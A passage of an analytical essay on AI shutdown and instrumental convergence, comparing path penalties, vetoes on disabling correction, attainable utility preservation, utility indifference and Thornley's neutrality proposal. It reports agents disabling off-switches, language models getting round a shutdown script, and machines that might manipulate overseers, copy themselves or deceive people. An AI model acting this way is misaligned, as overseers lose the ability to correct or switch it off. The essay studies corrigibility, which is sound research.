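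Broome's test can't settle that, because it concerns what a rational agent may care about, and a capable machine might not be rational in his sense. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a machine could plan very well and still care which dead key it presses. Broome could call that preference unreasonable, but the machine would be just as likely to act on it.

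## Outcome goals with a small term for the path

Most people who want a result also care a little about how they get it. A coffee robot might want coffee on the desk and mind slightly about each door it forces on the way. The utility of a history *h* that ends in state *s* is then

U(*h*) = *v*(*s*) + *p*(*h*),

where *v* is the outcome value and *p* is the path term. Without the path term, On is better for 16/17 of goals. If the outcome value is zero and *p* is arbitrary, the share is one half, at least for a machine that can go on pressing dead keys.

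In a deterministic environment, the machine will reach any given end state by the path it likes best, so each end state is worth *v*(*s*) plus the highest path term among the paths that lead there. If a robot can fetch coffee through either of two corridors and only one has a locked door, it takes the other, and its dislike of forcing doors doesn't change how much it values fetching the coffee. If both corridors have locked doors, it values fetching the coffee slightly less.

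### When every path term is small

Suppose the path term lies between −*e* and *e* for every history but is otherwise arbitrary. It could depend on which dead keys the machine presses, or on whether the machine obeyed an order to switch off. Let *V* be the value of the Off state and *M* the value of the best end state after On. The best plan that begins with On is worth at least *M* − *e*, and no plan that begins with Off is worth more than *V* + *e*. So On is certainly better if

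*M* − *V* > 2*e*.

The same holds when outcomes depend on chance, with *M* and *V* as the best expected outcome values, because an average of path terms between −*e* and *e* also lies between −*e* and *e*. Adding the same amount to every path term doesn't change how the paths rank, so only the gap between the largest and smallest path terms matters. If the path term is a penalty between 0 and *e*, a lead of more than *e* is enough.

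To find how many goals have a lead of more than *d* = 2*e*, take outcome values that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For a given *V*, at least one of the 16 end states is worth more than *V* + *d* with probability 1 − (*V* + *d*)^16. Averaging this over values of *V* from 0 to 1 − *d* gives

1 − *d* − (1 − *d*^17)/17.

With *e* = 0.05, at least 84 per cent of goals still favour On, and a majority do up to about *e* = 0.22. Both figures are for the worst case for On, in which every path after On gets −*e* and every path after Off gets *e*. If half of all goals had that bias and half had the opposite bias, 92 per cent would favour On at *e* = 0.05.

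The minimum falls by about one percentage point for each 0.01 added to *d*. The best of 16 random values is usually close to 1, so On's lead is roughly 1 − *V*, which is about as likely to be small as large.

The counting rule gave the same answer for every continuous distribution of outcome values, but this formula doesn't, because it depends on how much better On is than Off. As before, hard-to-please agents want almost nothing but one end state, and easy-to-please agents are content with almost any end state but one. Without a path term, On is better for 16/17 of the goals of either kind. If the path term gives On a penalty of 0.01, the share stays at 16/17 for hard-to-please agents but drops to 1/17 for easy-to-please agents. Nearly all easy-to-please agents can get almost everything they want from Off, so even this small penalty is enough to make them accept it.

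### A fixed cost for staying on

Now suppose someone has ordered the machine to switch off, and its goal gives On a fixed penalty *c* for disobeying. On is better if *M* − *c* is greater than *V*, so the formula above, with *d* = *c*, gives the exact share.

| Cost of On | Share of goals for which On is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 74% |
| 0.44 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
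| 1 | 0% |

The fixed penalty also limits the effect of extra options. When only outcomes mattered, the share of goals favouring On approached 1 as the number of end states after On increased. With a penalty of *c*, the share can never exceed 1 − *c*. For example, with a penalty of 0.1, a machine that can reach 1,024 end states still prefers Off under 10 per cent of goals, because the Off state is worth more than 0.9 under those goals and no end state is worth more than 1.

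In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes sketches a proposal of this form. A paperclip maximiser scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, that there will be lots of paperclips and that humans will remain in control, and then combines the scores, for instance as a weighted average. Byrnes counts control as a concern with the path because a machine could disempower people now and hand power back much later, and the final state would look the same.

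Suppose On scores 0 for control, Off scores 1, and control has weight *w*. The difference in control then puts On behind Off by *w*/(1 − *w*) in units of outcome value. On is better for 83 per cent of goals when control has a weight of 10 per cent, and for 51 per cent when it has a weight of 30 per cent. With equal weights, no goal favours On. Byrnes accepts that a machine of this kind will make fewer paperclips than one whose only goal is to make them. He regards this as an unavoidable feature of the strategic situation, not a flaw in the design.

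### Costs relative to the stakes

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change any choice. If outcomes are worth between 0 and *k* instead of between 0 and 1, a penalty of *c* has the same effect as a penalty of *c*/*k* on the original scale. With a penalty of 0.1, On is better for 84 per cent of goals when outcomes are worth up to 1, 93 per cent when they are worth up to 10, and 44 per cent when they are worth up to 0.2.

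So a path term is small only relative to what is at stake. A robot that won't force a door to deliver a cup of coffee may force one to deliver medicine, even though it minds forcing doors just as much. Good behaviour on minor tasks is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour on major ones, unless the path term grows with the stakes or no outcome can outweigh it.

Penalties can also add up over time. *IncentRL* (2026) defines the reward at each step as the task reward minus a penalty multiplied by a fixed weight, *β*. Suppose the machine loses 0.01 for each step it runs before reaching its end state, and the end state's value counts only once. After 10 steps the total penalty is 0.1, and On is better for 84 per cent of goals. That share falls to about half after 44 steps and to zero after 100. If the end state's value also counts at every step, the value at stake grows as fast as the total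 penalty, and the share stays at about 93 per cent however long the machine runs.

Separate penalties can add up in the same way. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model that lost between 0.1 and 0.3 points for each of several faults, including repetition, lack of diversity and echoing text. Its positive rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8, so the combined penalties could outweigh them, and the model ended up copying simple text from its prompt. Cutting the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent restored the balance between penalties and rewards. (The paper gives the original total penalty as 0.85 in one place and 2.8 in another.) *RLNVR* recommends keeping total penalties below half of a typical reward. In the shutdown example, where an average outcome is worth 0.5, this rule would allow a penalty of up to 0.25, and On would be better for at least 69 per cent of goals.

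### A separate value for every path

A path term can also be large yet have almost no effect. Suppose the machine presses extra keys along the way, so that 1,000 paths lead to each of the 16 end states after On and 16,000 paths lead to the Off state. Each path gets a random value between 0 and 1, independent of everything else. The path term then has the same range as the outcome value, so the 2*e* bound gives no guarantee.

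But the best of 1,000 random values is on average only 1/1,001 short of 1. The machine can therefore almost always reach its favourite end state after On by a path with a value of nearly 1, and no path to Off has a value above 1. Having more paths to Off thus reduces On's lead by at most about 0.001 on average. Each reduction of 0.01 in the lead lowers the share of goals for which On is better by at most one percentage point. That share is therefore at least 16/17 − 1/1,001, or 94.0 per cent, compared with 94.1 per cent when only outcomes matter.

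This differs from a fixed penalty because the machine can choose its path. With 1,000 independent values to choose from, it can find a good path to any end state, but it can't avoid a penalty that applies to every path after On. Suppose instead that all paths after On share one random value between 0 and 1 and all paths after Off share another. The path term is no larger than before, but On is now better for only 80 per cent of goals.

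If we keep the number of paths fixed and multiply all the path values by the same factor, the share eventually falls to one half. The table gives approximate results.

| Largest path value, if the best outcome is worth 1 | Share of goals for which On is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 53% |

When path values are very large, the machine takes the path with the highest path value, whatever its outcome. Half of the 32,000 paths begin with Off, so the share is the same as for arbitrary histories.

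The share depends roughly on the largest path value divided by the number of paths to each end state. In the original shutdown example, with one path to each end state after On and 16 to Off, path values between 0 and 1 are enough to lower the share to 75 per cent. With a thousand times as many paths, path values would have to be about a thousand times as large to have the same effect.

So whether a little concern for the path preserves convergence depends on which quantity grows faster. A real machine usually has an enormous number of ways to reach an outcome, which favours convergence. But the calculation assumes that path values have a maximum. If they followed a bell curve, the best of 16,000 would on average beat the best of 1,000 by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the share would be noticeably lower. The calculation also assumes that path values are independent, which is unrealistic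 because someone who minds breaking a promise minds it on every path that breaks one. If every path after On breaks the same promise, the result is a fixed penalty again.

### Attainable utility preservation

Researchers have built path terms of this kind into agents to keep them from causing damage that their reward doesn't penalize. A robot rewarded for crossing a room may knock over a vase on the way. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but can't list everything that might go wrong.

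Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a general penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent its main reward and a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. At each step, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after a given action and how well it could pursue the same goal after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences:

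Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|,

where *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*)/Scale(*s*),

where *R* is the main reward, *λ* is the penalty weight and Scale(*s*) is usually the total of the *Q*ᵢ after doing nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it changes the agent's prospects for many goals, so it incurs a large penalty. Walking round the crate incurs a small one.

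The method relies on an assumption close to instrumental convergence, which is that an action that makes many random goals harder to achieve will probably do the same to the goal the designers should have specified. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Turner says that in 2019 he had only intuitive reasons to believe this, such as the fact that a dead agent can't achieve anything. He wrote his paper on power-seeking partly to find out what about the world makes it true.

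In the shutdown example, the effect of the penalty depends on what happens if the machine does nothing. Suppose the machine has a large number of random auxiliary goals about end states, and the penalty applies only to its first choice. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, a penalty of about 0.9 times *λ* applies to On. With the 2019 paper's default weight of 0.67, On is then better for only 34 per cent of goals. If doing nothing keeps the machine running, the penalty applies to Off, and On is better for more than 99.9 per cent of goals. This fits the stated aim of an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down.

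The penalty uses absolute differences for the same reason. If only losses of ability counted, the agent would not be penalised for avoiding shutdown, because doing so leaves it with more ability than shutdown would. In one of the 2019 tests, an agent on a small grid would be switched off within two steps unless it disabled its off-switch. The agent left the switch alone under the full method but disabled it when only losses were penalised. It also disabled the switch under relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

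An agent using a simpler version, which compared its prospects only one step ahead, also disabled the switch. After doing nothing for one step, the agent could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately appeared to make little difference. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, this comparison gives a penalty of 1. Comparing prospects at the point where shutdown would have happened gives a penalty of 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996.

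*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still compares each step with doing nothing, but it penalises only negative effects. That seems sensible for side effects such as broken vases, but the off-switch test suggests it could fail to penalise an agent for avoiding shutdown.

The choice of comparison can also create new incentives. If the agent compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back so that it breaks. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive but leaves another problem. AXRP host Daniel Filan gives an example from a paper by Krakovna, in which a robot opens a door on its way out and the wind will break something inside unless the robot closes it. Closing the door changes what would happen if the robot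 did nothing, so the penalty discourages it.

(Some penalties for side effects aren't path terms at all. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, penalise a skill for changing variables other than its target, in some versions by comparing only the first state with the last. If the starting state is fixed, such a penalty is part of the outcome value. It didn't reduce the agents' control either: the resulting skills reached about three times as many states as ordinary ones.)

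### How the penalty weight changed behaviour

In the 2019 grid experiments, the agent's behavior depended on the size of the penalty relative to the reward. Reaching the goal square gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for reaching the goal was therefore also 1, and weighting it by *λ* left a net reward of 1 − *λ*. When *λ* was above 1, the agent never went to the goal, and when *λ* was very small, side effects returned. The simple version left the off-switch alone only when *λ* was above 1, so no single weight let it both reach the goal and accept shutdown.

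Turner and colleagues also prove that multiplying both the main reward and *λ* by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. Designers who tune *λ* on a task worth 1 and then use the same value on a task worth 10 have in effect divided *λ* by 10. In the shutdown example, if doing nothing leads to shutdown, that reduction would raise the share of goals favouring On from 34 to 88 per cent.

The following year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which an agent creates or removes cells that live or die by simple rules. The paper used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from what the agent saw while moving at random. It counted disturbances to green cells, which the main reward ignored, as side effects. On the task used to compare weights, an agent with a final weight of 0.1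 earned 98 per cent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused just over half as many side effects. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving.

The penalised agent caused 39 per cent of the ordinary agent's side effects on one task but about three quarters on another. On the first task it also earned 11 per cent more reward than the ordinary agent. This can't happen with optimal agents, because an optimal agent without a penalty already earns the most reward possible. The penalty may have helped the agent learn. So a penalty that would make an optimal agent less effective can make a trained one more effective, and the shares computed here can't be used to predict that effect.

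Turner later became less hopeful about the method for very capable systems. On AXRP he describes the penalty as an "impact knob" and expects competing firms to keep turning it up to let their systems do more. More valuable tasks would also let systems do more, even if the setting stayed the same.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the weight automatically, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it after safe ones. They prove that if every action except the cautious default carries some penalty, the agent always takes the default once the weight exceeds a finite threshold. This threshold is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of the utility gained by departing from the default to the penalty for doing so. By the same reasoning, in the shutdown example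 with a fixed cost, On is never better once the cost reaches 1.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Most of this work has used reinforcement learning in simple environments. For language-model agents, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for irreversible or risky actions during evaluation, not training. But some recent experiments add a path penalty to training.

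In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained small language models on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, such as reading a file before changing it or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. With a reward for success alone, the models solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for each violation, a bonus for compliance and a few demonstrations brought violations close to zero and kept success high. With a penalty but no reward for success, the models stopped doing the tasks in every run, because doing nothing was the easiest way to avoid breaking rules.

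Li and Shi found a similar effect on real command-line tasks, where the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. The model completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so this result is weak evidence of how a more capable model would weigh success against following the rules.

In the first set of tasks, a model could usually succeed without breaking a rule, so the penalty changed how it worked without giving it much reason to give up on the outcome. The same can happen with shutdown. If at least one path to every end state breaks no rule, each end state keeps its full value however large the penalty is, and On remains better for 16/17 of goals. An agent can therefore follow its rules almost perfectly and still have the usual reason to stay on, unless staying on itself breaks a rule. (Training on such a reward doesn't guarantee a goal of this form.)

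Often there is no harmless path, or the agent doesn't find it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another outside their intended workflow, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the test cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also cut the proportion of requests granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. The penalty made some outcomes less attractive, so the agents avoided some of the harm by helping less. When they instead received feedback from an automatic check about errors their earlier changes had caused, they could keep granting favours, because the feedback helped them find safer paths to the same outcomes.

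## Goals with strong rules about the path

A robot with a strict rule against forcing doors won't force one, even if doing so would let it deliver much more coffee. It looks for the best outcome among the paths that the rule permits. If its goal instead included only a small penalty for forcing doors, it would force one when the gain was large enough. A strict rule could also stop a machine from resisting shutdown, but how much instrumental convergence a rule removes depends on which paths it excludes.

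### A veto on disabling correction

A simple rule of this kind comes from an online discussion of Turner's work, where the person who presented it credited a member of a chat server for AI researchers. The utility of a history *h* is

U(*h*) = 0 if the agent ever disables correction in *h*, and *R*(last state) if not,

where *R* is positive for every state, and correction means people's ability to switch the agent off or change its goals. Disabling correction is never best, because it fixes the utility at 0 whatever happens later, while a plan that avoids it always ends with a positive value. This remains true when outcomes depend on chance, since an average of positive numbers is positive. The agent only needs to have some other action available at each step.

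In the shutdown example, suppose someone has ordered the machine to switch off, and it can choose On only by disabling the switch. On is then worth 0 under every goal, so its share falls from 16/17 to zero. This stays true if we add end states after On or multiply all the outcome values by ten, which would have made a fixed penalty ten times less effective.

The veto is less strict about accidents. Suppose the rule also covers accidental breakage, and the machine is considering a plan that might break the switch. If outcome values run from 0.01 to 1, it will accept up to a 99 per cent risk of breaking the switch to replace the worst outcome with the best. If they run from 100 to 101, it will accept only about a 1 per cent risk, although the gap between the best and worst outcomes is almost the same. So designers who want the machine to be careful with the switch also have to decide how far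 above zero to set the values of ordinary outcomes.

Developers can also put such a rule into words. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

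The results suggest that how clearly a rule ranks shutdown against the task can matter a great deal. But an instruction isn't a utility function, and as Thorstad points out, the results come from a single task with nothing serious at stake.

### Why the machine may still manipulate people

The veto applies only to what its designers count as disabling correction. Suppose the overseer will press the switch with probability *q* unless the machine talks her out of it. Talking doesn't disable the switch, so every path keeps its outcome value. If the machine stays silent, its expected value is *qV* + (1 − *q*)*M*, where *V* is the value of the Off state and *M* is the value of the best end state after On, as before. If it talks her out of pressing, it gets *M*. Manipulation is therefore better whenever *M* is greater than *V*, however small *q* is, and this is true of 16/17 of goals. Under the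 remaining goals, the machine does better by talking her into pressing.

The person who presented the veto anticipated this, noting that manipulation could still be among the best choices and that the rule seemed hacky because it just singles out the bad action. The machine could also copy itself to a computer that the switch doesn't control, or pay someone else to cut the wire. Designers can forbid each of these actions, but if they miss one route to the same 16 end states, that route is best for 16/17 of goals.

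Manipulation is also hard to put on a list. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people want. A machine is resisting if it avoids shutdown by deceiving its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user.

A reader of *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argued more generally that such rules fall short because goals about histories can't easily express causation. Byrnes had suggested a ranking in which it is best if nobody presses the off-switch, second best if someone presses it and the machine turns off, and worst if someone presses it and the machine stays on. A machine with this ranking would obey the switch, but it would also have a reason to stop people from pressing it. According to the reader, the ranking only requires pressing and shutdown to go together, whereas people want pressing to cause shutdown.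 Whether it does depends on what would have happened if nobody had pressed the switch.

Byrnes replied that one could score complete histories from a "God's-eye view", giving low scores to those in which the machine manipulates people. The score might even depend on what the machine's algorithm is trying to do. The reader saw a problem of self-reference. Suppose the highest-ranked history contains a machine that plays tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. A machine that searches through many strategies and settles on tit-for-tat is a different machine, so it can't bring about that history. Ignoring the machine's reasoning when scoring histories avoids this problem, and the reader accepted that this would often be possible. But such a score would also miss any manipulation that shows only in the machine's motives.

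### Scoring plans for results and for control

Byrnes's own design uses a broad concept instead of a list. His paperclip maximiser scores each plan on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on whether "the humans will remain in control".

A ranking of future states can't replace the second score. If the machine locks people up in 2030 and hands power back just before 2100, a ranking of states in 2100 would rank this the same as a plan under which people kept control throughout, unless the states include a record of the past. Byrnes thinks many ordinary concepts also span a stretch of time. "Going to the football game" covers what someone does now, what they will do later and what they expect to happen during and after the game.

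Byrnes leaves open how the machine should combine the scores. With a weighted average, some outcomes can outweigh control unless control has at least half of the weight. Designers could instead multiply the scores. If Off has a control score of 1 and On has a control score of *k*, On is better when *kM* is greater than *V*, which is true for a share of goals equal to *k* × 16/17. This share is 47 per cent at *k* = 0.5, 9 per cent at *k* = 0.1 and zero at *k* = 0. The last case is the same as the veto, so the veto is a version of Byrnes's agent in which the control score can only be 0 or 1.

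If the machine understands control as people do, this design discourages more of the usual instrumental steps than a veto on disabling the switch does. Deceiving the overseer, escaping to another computer and taking over the power grid would all score badly. The machine would still have reason to take steps that leave people in charge, such as earning money with permission or staying on when nobody objects.

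The machine would also have reason to protect its own goals, and here Byrnes relies on instrumental convergence. If the machine considered a plan to delete its control score or to build a successor without one, that plan would score badly for control, so the machine would reject it. Byrnes concedes that the machine could still do either by accident.

### Whether the concept of control is too vague

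One worry is that "the humans will remain in control" has no precise meaning, especially in situations unlike any the machine has learned from. Byrnes calls this a hard, open question. He expects a machine to learn the concept as people do, from books and videos, and to detect when the ideas that make it up no longer fit together. It could then rate the plan lower or ask a person. He says he isn't certain that this concept is exactly the right one, and suggests combining it with others, such as "I'm being helpful".

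Even a small error rate could matter, because the machine searches through many plans. Suppose it has 100 ways to stay on, each of which leads to all 16 end states, and the control score has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one plan is wrongly approved, and On is best for about 60 per cent of goals. With 1,000 such plans, that share returns to 94 per cent. Real errors would probably be correlated, which makes it more likely that no plan is wrongly approved. But a check on unusual plans helps only if it rejects plans that the control score wrongly approves.

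One critic told Byrnes that he should formalise the idea mathematically, at least for a toy environment, and that earlier attempts had failed. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise such concepts, though human brains evidently use them. He added that he was rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed, not offering a plan that works. Someone can refute an argument that a certain method could never prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, without having a proof of the hypothesis. That is a fair defence, but it leaves the mixed agent as a possibility that nobody has ruled out, not a design that anyone could build. By 2025 Byrnes described himself as somewhat more sceptical of the approach than two years earlier.

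### Whether reflection turns mixed goals into pure ones

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) asks whether the mixed agent's desire for results would squash its other concerns as it reflected on its goals. Byrnes thinks this idea is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he is a bit uncertain. In his view, a machine optimises only what it wants to optimise, and people wrongly picture "optimization pressure" as an outside force acting on it. He thinks they also wrongly picture a machine that follows its rules grudgingly and looks for loopholes, whereas someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend will put all their intelligence and creativity into being one.

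A commenter replied that even an enthusiastic agent looks for loopholes. It will search for unusual plans that satisfy both its constraint and its other goals, and it will think of these plans as clever rather than as loopholes. The commenter compared such constraints to disgust at picking up insects. A person who feels this disgust may happily get someone else to pick them up, and may even want to lose the feeling if it gets in the way. Similarly, a machine that objects only to committing murder itself needn't build a successor with that objection, whereas a machine that wants more people to live will want its successor to want that too.

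Byrnes answered with a different kind of goal, which is for the world to keep a certain property at all times. A machine whose goal is for people to stay in control continuously has no reason to build a successor that takes control away from them. The commenter agreed that such goals would carry over to successors, but would still call them goals about consequences. Such a goal gives the machine a reason against On even if people would get their control back later, and this matters more for convergence than the label does.

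Another participant argued that honesty and integrity would carry over too, because a person of integrity told to build an honest successor would either try or admit that they weren't going to. The commenter accepted this but said it assumes higher-level preferences that already hold up under search, and that nobody knows how to build such preferences to survive large increases in intelligence and in the number of available options.

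Another argument in the discussion was that a machine with two utility functions, each applying in different circumstances, would rewrite itself so that the current one keeps applying. In the shutdown example, suppose the machine acts only on outcomes until someone orders it to switch off, and only on obedience afterwards. If it expects an order, deleting the obedience function beforehand is better for 16/17 of goals. But if a single utility function combines outcome and control, and deleting the control score counts as taking control from people, deletion is no better than choosing On directly. With at least half of the weight on control, deletion is not better for any goal.

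So whether the mixed agent is stable depends on how its concerns fit together. Reflection gives a machine no reason to drop a concern that is part of the goal with which it judges its plans. This doesn't show that a machine whose goals began as a jumble of trained habits would end up with a goal of that kind. The two sides were closer at the end than their tone suggests, since the commenter also expected advanced AI to have partly mixed goals. (Byrnes had attributed the opposite expectation to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, but qualified this after the commenter objected.)

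### Competition and training

Even a stable mixed agent might lose out to machines that pursue only outcomes. Byrnes accepted in 2021 that it would make fewer paperclips. In 2025 he replied that it could still win, because he expects a single superintelligent AI to end up in charge. He argues that people aren't pure outcome-seekers, but an AI comparable to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could prevent any rival from ever existing.

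This reply helps only if the mixed machine is built before its rivals. It also fits poorly with the control score, because a machine that prevents every rival AI from being built has to seek a lot of power, and it can leave people in control only if they want it to do this and can still stop it. If Byrnes is right about competition, the mixed agents that win will be those whose concept of control permits much of the behaviour that convergence claims predict.

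Training may be a greater threat than rivals. Methods that select for high reward may, in the limit, favour machines whose only goal is reward. Byrnes finds this worry real and scary for the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on a machine's actions and their results. He thinks human brains produce compassion and respect for norms with rewards that also depend on a person's thoughts. A similar method might work for machines, but he calls the science of such rewards underdeveloped.

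### Utility indifference

Byrnes's essay at first described earlier research on shutdown as a search for a suitable utility function over future states, but readers corrected him. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference method defines rewards on histories. A 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues assigns utility to the whole history of its three-step problem, which consists of an action, an observation and a second action.

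The method adds a bonus to the machine's utility when someone switches it off, to make up for the utility it loses. Suppose its best end state after On is worth 0.9 and the Off state is worth 0.3. If the utility function adds 0.6 whenever someone presses the switch, the machine's expected utility is 0.9 either way, so it has no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. The bonus is a path term because it depends on whether someone pressed the switch. It makes allowing a press and preventing one equally good under every goal, so if interfering reduces utility even slightly, leaving the switch alone is the better choice.

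This removes the incentive for manipulation that the veto left in place, at least regarding the switch. But it also removes any reason to keep the switch working, so, as Byrnes notes, the machine wouldn't repair it if it broke. The bonus also has to be exact. If the best end state became worth 0.91 and the bonus stayed at 0.6, the machine would again prefer not to be switched off.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

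Thornley calls this balance a knife edge. An agent with complete preferences can compare any two options, so if it is indifferent between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to either will make it prefer the improved one. To avoid this, he proposes agents with incomplete preferences.

For example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent this pattern, because both kinds of mint would need the same utility as pistachio. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

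A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an agent's life, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Improving the longer of two trajectories never makes the agent prefer it to the shorter one. A POST agent therefore has no single utility function over histories. It can be described with a separate utility function for each length, but the values of these functions can't be compared with each other.

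(Agents with incomplete preferences can fall into series of trades that leave them worse off. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and keeping to it, whether or not philosophers consider that rational.)

POST alone doesn't stop a machine from resisting shutdown. In the shutdown example, Off and On lead to lives of different lengths, so a POST machine would choose between them at random and resist shutdown half of the time, whatever its goal. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will live. Every action leaves at least a tiny probability of every length, so the agent always chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths.

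He then needs two more conditions. First, the agent must lack a preference between lotteries that don't cover the same lengths. He derives this from POST and some additional assumptions. Second, if the agent lacks a preference between several lotteries, it must not give anything up to shift probability from one to another. For instance, someone with no preference between ice cream flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel that picks their flavour.

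Neutrality follows from these conditions. Lotteries X and Y can each be split into parts, one for each possible length of life. Suppose X is better than Y for at least one length and no worse for any other. The agent has no preference between the parts of X, because their lengths differ. Choosing Y over X would therefore mean accepting something worse in order to shift probability between parts among which the agent has no preference. So the agent chooses X, regardless of how the choice affects its chances of survival.

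Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip with probability 0.9 (a short life) and 3 with probability 0.1 (a long one). If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip in each case but the odds reverse, so it makes none with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9. An ordinary maximiser resists because that gives 1.8 expected paperclips, against 1.2 for allowing shutdown. A neutral agent allows shutdown because that is better both for a short life (1 against 0) and for a long one (3 against 2).

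### Neutrality in the shutdown example

Suppose that if the machine allows shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of ending in the Off state and a 10 per cent chance of choosing among the 16 end states. Resisting reverses these odds but carries a fixed penalty, however long the machine runs. An ordinary maximiser resists if 0.8 × (*M* − *V*) is greater than the penalty. If outcome values are independent and uniform, the following shares of ordinary maximisers resist.

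| Cost of resisting | Goals for which an ordinary maximiser resists | What a neutral machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | Chooses at random |
| 0.01 | 93% | Never resists |
| 0.1 | 82% | Never resists |
| 0.4 | 44% | Never resists |

A loss that hardly affects an ordinary maximiser is enough to stop a neutral machine from resisting, whatever its goal. Thornley thinks resisting almost always uses up something, if only time or energy that the machine could have put towards its goal. This also deters resistance by manipulation, which the veto permitted, and it works without people having to define manipulation or control.

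But the machine has to treat very small probabilities as more than zero. If it rounded them down to zero, allowing and resisting would again lead to different lengths, and it would go back to choosing at random, regardless of what it values.

Neutrality removes only the convergence that comes from preferring a longer or shorter life. Suppose the machine can enter a room with one end state or a room with 16, and its life will be the same length either way. The room with 16 is still better for 16/17 of goals. A neutral paperclip maximiser may still gather resources and deceive people if this gives it more paperclips in a life of any given length. It might disempower people in other ways but still let them switch it off.

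Some resistance to shutdown can also remain. Thornley imagines a machine that builds its factory on top of the off-switch because that is the most convenient site. He suggests giving people several ways to shut a machine down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. A machine might also build helpers that aren't neutral. Thornley argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that training a different kind of helper would be difficult and easier to notice.

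The case is harder if surviving after resistance would be evidence that the machine is powerful. In a modified version of the paperclip example, a machine that resists and survives expects to make 10 paperclips. Resisting is still worse for a short life (0 paperclips against 1) but is now better for a long one (10 against 3), so the argument for neutrality no longer settles the choice. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the machine maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the odds of each length of life. If it gives the long life a fixed weight *w* and the short life 1 − *w*, it resists when *w* is greater than 1/8.

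Thornley doubts that such cases matter much in practice. Surviving after cooperation would also be good news, because it suggests that people will let the machine pursue its goals. Surviving after very little resistance would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after a lot, so the machine would barely resist. In his example, this resistance raises its chance of a long life only from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

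### Training agents to be neutral

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and his co-authors give them less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents can't see or remember which lengths they chose before, so they can't alternate, and their best strategy is to choose at random.

Thorstad describes the latest experiments, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley. They trained agents to collect coins on small grids. The agents could make the game longer by stepping on a button, and the researchers scored them on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths an agent chooses,

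−Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

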